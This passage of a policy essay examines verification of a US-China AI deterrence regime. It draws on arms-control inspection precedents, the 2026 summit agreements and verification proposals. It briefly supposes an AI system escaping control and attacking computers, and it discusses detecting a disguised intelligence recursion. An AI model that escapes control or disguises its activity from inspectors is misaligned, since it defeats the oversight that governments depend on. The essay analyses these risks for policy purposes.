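(1 − *q*)*G* > *C*

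If success is worth 20 times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter, compared with more than 80% if success is worth five times the cost. Aschenbrenner and "Superintelligence Strategy" both describe the value of success as enormous, so sabotage probably has to be highly reliable to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, it might choose safer methods than a recursion, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair case that MAIM could slow a rival down, but it is weaker than the original claim that no country would dare to try.

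In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr answers the 2025 reply and proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States would disperse, conceal and harden its own. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would be worth a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making American AI more resilient. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr thinks, the two countries could get by with less inspection. If it isn't, both would need inspection, and concealed and scattered data centers would make it much harder.

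### Time to respond

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, thinks that a recursion may move too fast for anyone to identify and stop. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he also argues that the case for inspection is circular. A country can't credibly threaten sabotage over a red line it can't monitor. It can't monitor the line without inspection, but it is supposed to get inspection by threatening sabotage.

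The circle is less of a problem while AI companies are easy to spy on. Beijing can use rough intelligence to make a rough threat, which might get it some access and then better information. But if Washington locked down its labs, as Aschenbrenner advises, this would stop working, and Beijing would have to threaten something other than the AI project to get its inspectors in. Abecassis likens that to blackmail.

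On speed, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would be long enough to disrupt it. A fast recursion, though, could build a worrying lead within weeks. Their better answer is that inspection could help states enforce an earlier red line if waiting for a recursion proves too late.

This brings them close to Abecassis, who wants red lines at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. He later co-wrote a proposal with Scher and colleagues for a coalition, led by the US and China, that would limit the scale of AI training, with verification as a key part. An early red line is also easier to inspect, because counting chips needs only level 3, whereas recognizing a recursion needs level 4. But an early limit would also hold back useful AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues would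 rather leave alone.

### The missing verifier

AI verifiers would reduce false alarms, separate monitoring from theft and make level 4 tolerable for the host. Delaney thinks that whether a MAIM standoff could last depends crucially on verification, because without it each side would be tempted to cheat first. But Arnold warned in 2025 that the verifier might not be ready until after AI had passed the critical thresholds. This is a real danger, because a verifier able to recognize a disguised recursion may have to be nearly as capable as the systems it inspects.

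Hendrycks and Khoja reply that research since their paper paints an "early yet promising picture", and that verification could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. This is reasonable as a research plan, but in the meantime MAIM has to rely mostly on spying, where mistakes are most likely. The verifier still seems some way off. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy published this September that recommends that the United States build, among other things, technology for verifying possible agreements. For now, two governments that wanted to calm the standoff would have to start with declarations, chip counts and carefully managed visits by people.

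## How much inspection has Washington accepted, and could it accept more for AI?

Washington has let foreign inspectors onto private American property before, including, for 13 years, Soviet and later Russian officials. Washington accepted inspectors most easily where they could learn little, and it usually kept a way to refuse them access to sites that held secrets still in use.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

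The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each country watched the other destroy its missiles and could visit declared bases at short notice, 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia, where workers assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. One of its stages looked from the outside like a stage of the banned SS-20. The United States had no comparable plant, so the Soviets went to Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

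The inspectors monitored the plant in Magna from the summer of 1988 until 2001. They could check departing vehicles big enough to carry a Pershing stage, but they had no right to roam the production buildings, where Hercules did other military work. This arrangement is roughly level 3 on the five-level scale, with people at the gate instead of sensors.

Washington could accept this because it was scrapping the Pershing II anyway, so the inspectors would learn little about any weapon it still needed. It was less willing to open other sites. In early 1987 American negotiators proposed inspections of suspect sites anywhere and at any time, but Washington dropped the idea in August, when Moscow seemed ready to agree. The official reason was that a complete ban needed less checking than a partial one. That was true, but American officials also disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors at sensitive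 sites in the United States. Similarly, in the chemical weapons talks, Washington proposed very intrusive inspections in 1984 and retreated from them in 1991.

### Chemical plants and the president's veto

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches much further into private business. Companies that make or use certain chemicals must declare them, and international inspectors visit the plants. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The convention lets the host manage access by putting away papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and limiting chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. That is level 4, and the limited chemical test is close to what an AI verifier would do.

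Congress added its own protections in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998:

- The government must first ask the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold for any reason. It then needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. For a challenge inspection it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
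- The president may refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

The warrants protect owners' constitutional rights, and the rule on samples protects trade and military secrets that laboratory analysis might reveal. The presidential veto is harder to defend, because the convention gives members no general right to refuse a challenge inspection. Washington could hardly object if other countries claimed a veto too.

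A veto also makes a refusal less informative, because innocent hosts can use it to protect unrelated secrets. In an invented example, 5% of suspected sites are breaking the rules, and guilty hosts refuse inspection 90% of the time. A refusal then means about a 70% chance of guilt if innocent hosts refuse 2% of the time, but only about 14% if they refuse 30% of the time. Washington misread Iraq's obstruction before 2003 because Iraq was protecting unrelated secrets.

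### A nuclear protocol with an exclusion

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and wider access than its ordinary inspections do. The agency developed it after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991. As a recognized nuclear power, the United States did not have to join, but it did, partly to persuade other countries to accept the same inspections and to show that its own nuclear industry would also bear the burden.

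The American version covers civilian nuclear activities, including privately owned ones, and lets the IAEA request access to declared locations. But it excludes "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", along with the locations and information associated with them. Washington decides what falls under the exclusion. It can also use managed access to protect sensitive information at the sites it opens.

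Even with these protections, the process was slow. The United States signed in 1998, the Senate approved the protocol in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. The exclusion did limited harm to the protocol's purpose, since everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons and nobody was using the inspections to check. But the same exclusion could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement that limited both countries.

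### The protocol Washington rejected

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant sites, visits to them and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other countries that Washington would not support it, even with changes to the text.

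Mahley argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheaters while putting biodefense work and companies' confidential information at risk. A small laboratory can make a biological weapon with much the same equipment that other laboratories use to make vaccines. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Washington thought that catching cheating required more inspection than it could safely allow. Supporters thought that some transparency was better than none, and many American allies were ready to accept the protocol.

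Washington also had secret biodefense work to protect from inspection. That September *The New York Times* reported on the projects, one of which had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called the work defensive and legal, but foreign inspectors would have had questions about it.

American policy on inspection may be shifting. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and develop an AI verification system for it. He gave few details, and using AI to check for biological weapons is different from letting anyone check American AI. Still, if Washington wants other countries to trust an AI inspector in their laboratories, it will have a harder time arguing that no such inspector could be trusted in an American data center.

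### What is different about AI

Private ownership is probably the easiest difference to deal with. Hercules was a defense contractor whose main customer was the government, while most AI companies serve the public, but Congress could open their sites through consent and warrants, as it did in the chemical law. Speed is harder to deal with. Under the chemical convention, a host may take up to 108 hours after a challenge team reaches the country to give it access. In that time, a recursion running at ten times normal speed would gain about 40 days on its rival.

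A chemical plant may also retain traces of what it made, but a data center can switch to another job in minutes, and its operators can delete the old files. Inspectors arriving days later would need records that the host could not have forged, such as the cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues propose. Much of the inspection for AI would therefore have to happen continuously or rely on evidence recorded before anyone asked for a visit.

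Secrets that can be copied, such as model weights, are a more serious problem. A thief could take a copy of the weights home, whereas a Soviet inspector who saw a rocket motor could not take the motor. The American ban on sending chemical samples abroad suggests that Congress might also forbid sending weights abroad. The neutral data center in Harack and colleagues' scheme would probably have to be in the United States to test American models, and China would presumably want another in China for Chinese models.

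Civilian and military work would also be harder to separate in AI. A nuclear submarine base is easy to leave off a list of civilian sites, but the same AI cluster could answer consumers' questions and do classified work on the same day. If Washington copied the wording of the nuclear exclusion, one classified customer might be enough to close the whole site to inspectors. Separate clusters would help, but the military one would be an obvious place to hide an intelligence recursion.

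AI doesn't match any of the four precedents neatly. An inspection gate like the one in Magna would work for chips, but algorithms are more like the knowledge in a biology laboratory, and Washington refused to accept inspection of those laboratories.

### What the 2026 summits agreed

The AI terms that Washington and Beijing have announced provide for talks and warnings, but not inspection. The Asia Society noted that Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington at first did not issue a matching statement.

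American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent wanted "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers but presented the idea as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion, though Beijing had long wanted to revisit them.

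The two governments adopted the channel days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. Each sets up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", schedules another round for November and creates a channel for incidents. The White House uses the term "super intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text is not an agreement about superintelligence in the stricter sense.

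Neither passage gives anyone a right to see a site, a chip or a record. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House does not define an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes wrote in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel is therefore a small part of level 2. It could still be useful if an AI system escaped control and attacked computers in both countries, because a quick warning might stop either government from blaming the other.

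Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails at the time because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

By November Trump's tone had changed somewhat. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Xi asked for closer communication and coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control (Xinhua, *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus*, 2026). Despite his talk of "joint guardrails", Trump opposed global rules that might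 constrain AI at the same gathering (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants a bilateral deal without an international regulator, but such a deal would still need some way to check compliance.

The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, reported by Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to examine command systems and weapons software,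 and a country could remove the human step in wartime with an update.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue round promised for November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, but a conversation between presidents is not a working session of specialists.

Security is one reason to prefer talking about testing methods. In *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), RAND warned that technical cooperation could help Chinese developers and saw less risk in nontechnical subjects, such as frameworks for managing risk. That advice is sensible for a first conversation, but it does little to help with verification, where the two countries would eventually have to examine the same equipment and agree on what it could reveal.

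### What researchers propose

Some American proposals would put only American inspectors in AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November that outside evaluators work inside the leading labs. They would serve American oversight, and China would learn their findings only if Washington passed them on. Beijing would have little reason to believe a favorable report. But domestic evaluators could make later inspection easier, because companies would get used to keeping records that an outsider can check and to protecting secrets during inspections.

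"Freedom of Action", a RAND strategy published in September, recommends building verification tools but does not call for foreign access now. This is the easiest option politically, and it addresses a real obstacle, since a president who wanted a deal during a crisis could not wait years for engineers to invent the sensors. But Beijing may not trust tools that Americans designed alone.

That is one reason the Safe AI Forum's joint paper by Shih and colleagues is useful. Its Chinese and Western authors discuss how to organize research on verification so that both countries trust the results. They also want to turn broad goals into claims specific enough to check, such as "this model passed these tests before release" rather than "this company develops AI safely."

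They describe three complementary approaches. Oversight-based verification relies on people and institutions, such as an auditor who examines a company's safety records. Proof-based verification relies on technical evidence, such as a cryptographic commitment showing that the tested model is the one now running. Infrastructure-based verification relies on physical equipment, such as a sensor that monitors traffic between chips. Each approach can be more or less intrusive. For example, an audit is at level 2 if the auditor reads a summary and close to level 5 if the auditor reads the code.

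In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario, called for a "verified slowdown". A slowdown would be harder to check than a list of sites, because research can speed up on chips a country already has. Verifying the pace of research would take at least level 4, and probably some contact with the researchers.

The most demanding proposal is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, require monitoring of clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and restrict dangerous research, while leaving current AI applications available. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so a cheater would have to link many small clusters or wait years.

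Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them, which covers levels 3 and 4. The limits on research go further than those levels, because they might ban an idea on a researcher's laptop. Scher and colleagues concede that verification may leak sensitive information. They accept that risk because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that shares their fear might accept it too, but one that mainly fears losing to China would see a leak as the larger danger.

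### The five levels compared

| Level | What Washington has accepted | What is agreed or proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Watching from outside | Satellite surveillance, which the INF Treaty protected from interference | Nothing new |
| 2. Declarations | Lists of missile, chemical and civilian nuclear sites | The incident channel (agreed); exchanges on testing (expected) |
| 3. Counts and sensors | Soviet inspectors at the gates in Magna | Chip tracking in the draft by Scher and colleagues; some infrastructure-based methods in Shih and colleagues |
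| 4. Shielded checks of activity | Managed access at chemical plants and civilian nuclear sites, with power to refuse | Checks on chip use; proof-based methods; probably the "verified slowdown" |
| 5. Open access | Nothing comparable in these four cases | The research controls in the draft by Scher and colleagues come closest |

Washington's record suggests it could accept considerably more inspection than the 2026 talks have produced. It has already accepted level 3 with a hostile superpower and level 4 at private companies. For commercial data centers, it could go about as far as Hendrycks and colleagues seem to want. For a secret government project, it would probably stop near Aschenbrenner's limit, since both the chemical law and the nuclear protocol let it keep inspectors away from national-security work.

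One compromise would be to let each country keep a declared reserve of chips that nobody could inspect. But even a reserve that looked modest to American negotiators could be big enough to hide a project the agreement was supposed to prevent. If a country had 10 million advanced chips, a 5% reserve would hold 500,000, far more than the thousands that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale use.
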